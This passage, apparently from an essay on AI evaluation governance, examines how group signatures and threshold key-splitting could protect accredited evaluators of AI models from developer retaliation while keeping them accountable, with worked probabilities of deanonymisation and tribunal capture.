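### A signature that doesn't say whose it is

Cryptographers have a tool for hiding identity while keeping some accountability. A group signature proves that one member of a group signed a document without showing which member. Suppose an accreditation body has approved 12 evaluators, and one of them tests a model remotely and raises an alarm. Her identity would go into escrow in four steps:

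1. When she joins, she creates a secret key and the accreditation body certifies it without seeing it. The body publishes a single public key for the whole group.
2. She signs her report. The signature contains a mathematical proof that she holds a certified key, along with her identity, encrypted so that only a tribunal can read it.
3. Anyone can use the group's public key to check that a member signed the report and that nobody has changed it since.
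4. If someone makes a serious complaint, the tribunal decides whether to decrypt her identity. It can then question or discipline her, and can prove that it has named the right person.

An ordinary anonymous report gives readers no such assurance, since a competitor could have written it. But the proof shows only that the signer is accredited. If a developer persuaded the accreditation body to admit a compliant evaluator, her passes would look as trustworthy as any other evaluator's.

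Most group signatures also prevent readers from telling whether two reports came from the same person, so readers can't see a run of 20 passes that would reveal a careless evaluator. Adding a permanent code number to her signature could let anyone follow her record, but a developer that identified her once would then know every report she had signed. It would be safer to let only the accreditation body see which reports came from the same evaluator.

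The scheme copes badly with a small field. With 12 members, a developer that knows nothing else has a one-in-12 chance of guessing the author. Suppose the report concerns a specialised hacking test that only three of them could have run. The chance rises to one in three. If the writing fits one of the three four times as well as it fits either of the others, the developer can be 67% sure:

4 / (4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.67

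Rewriting did not fully disguise the peer reviewers in Wang and Luo's experiments, and rewriting an evaluator's report would not hide the expertise that helps identify the evaluator. Admitting more evaluators would help only if they could plausibly have done the same work, and lowering the standard to admit them would defeat the purpose of accreditation.

The developer might also refuse to deal with all three until somebody named the author. A common fund and compulsory access would make this threat much weaker, because the developer could no longer refuse. Personal attacks and withdrawn job offers would still be possible.

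On-site work defeats the scheme more simply, because the developer knows who the evaluators are. OpenAI approves embedded evaluators by name, and the Illinois law lets a developer insist that auditors examine documents at its offices. The law also requires a list of everyone on the audit and the lead auditor's signature, so a group signature could not replace either. At most, a group signature could hide which member of a five-person team wrote a dissent, and people who have worked alongside the team for four months could probably guess.

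An institution could instead divide the job. Named evaluators would go on site, collect evidence and sign a record of what they requested and received. A separate panel, whose members are unknown to the developer, would read the evidence and sign the verdict as a group. This protects the people who decide, but the developer could then concentrate on influencing those who collect the evidence. Making them less inquisitive would be enough, because the panel would not see a transcript that nobody requested. The panel should therefore be able to send questions back and demand more evidence. Even then, its members may learn less than they would by talking to staff themselves.

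A captured tribunal could secretly tell a developer which evaluator raised an alarm, or it could refuse to identify a careless evaluator whose passes the developer liked. Splitting the tribunal's key among several people reduces the risk of secret disclosure. Suppose five people hold parts of the key, any three can open a signature together, and each has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are captured is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder.

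Requiring four of the five would cut the chance of a secret leak to about 0.05%. But two captured members could then block an honest investigation, and the chance of that is about 8%. With three out of five, the chance of each is 0.9%. These figures depend on the members being captured independently. If one minister appointed all five, or they all hoped to work for the same developer, splitting the key would achieve much less.

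The tribunal also needs rules about complaints, because a developer could file one just to learn an evaluator's name. It should not open a signature merely because an alarm delayed a release or later proved mistaken. It could first have a second evaluator repeat the test, and open the signature only if there was evidence of invented results, an undisclosed conflict of interest or serious carelessness. Even then, it could withhold the name from the developer until it had heard the evaluator's side, and continue to withhold it if it found that she had done nothing wrong.

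Each decision to open a signature should leave a record that no single keyholder can erase. The tribunal's members should work under their own names so that outsiders can look for ties to developers, although this makes them easier to threaten. A fixed, non-renewable term would remove one source of pressure, but it would not stop a government from freezing their bank accounts, as has happened to judges of the International Criminal Court.
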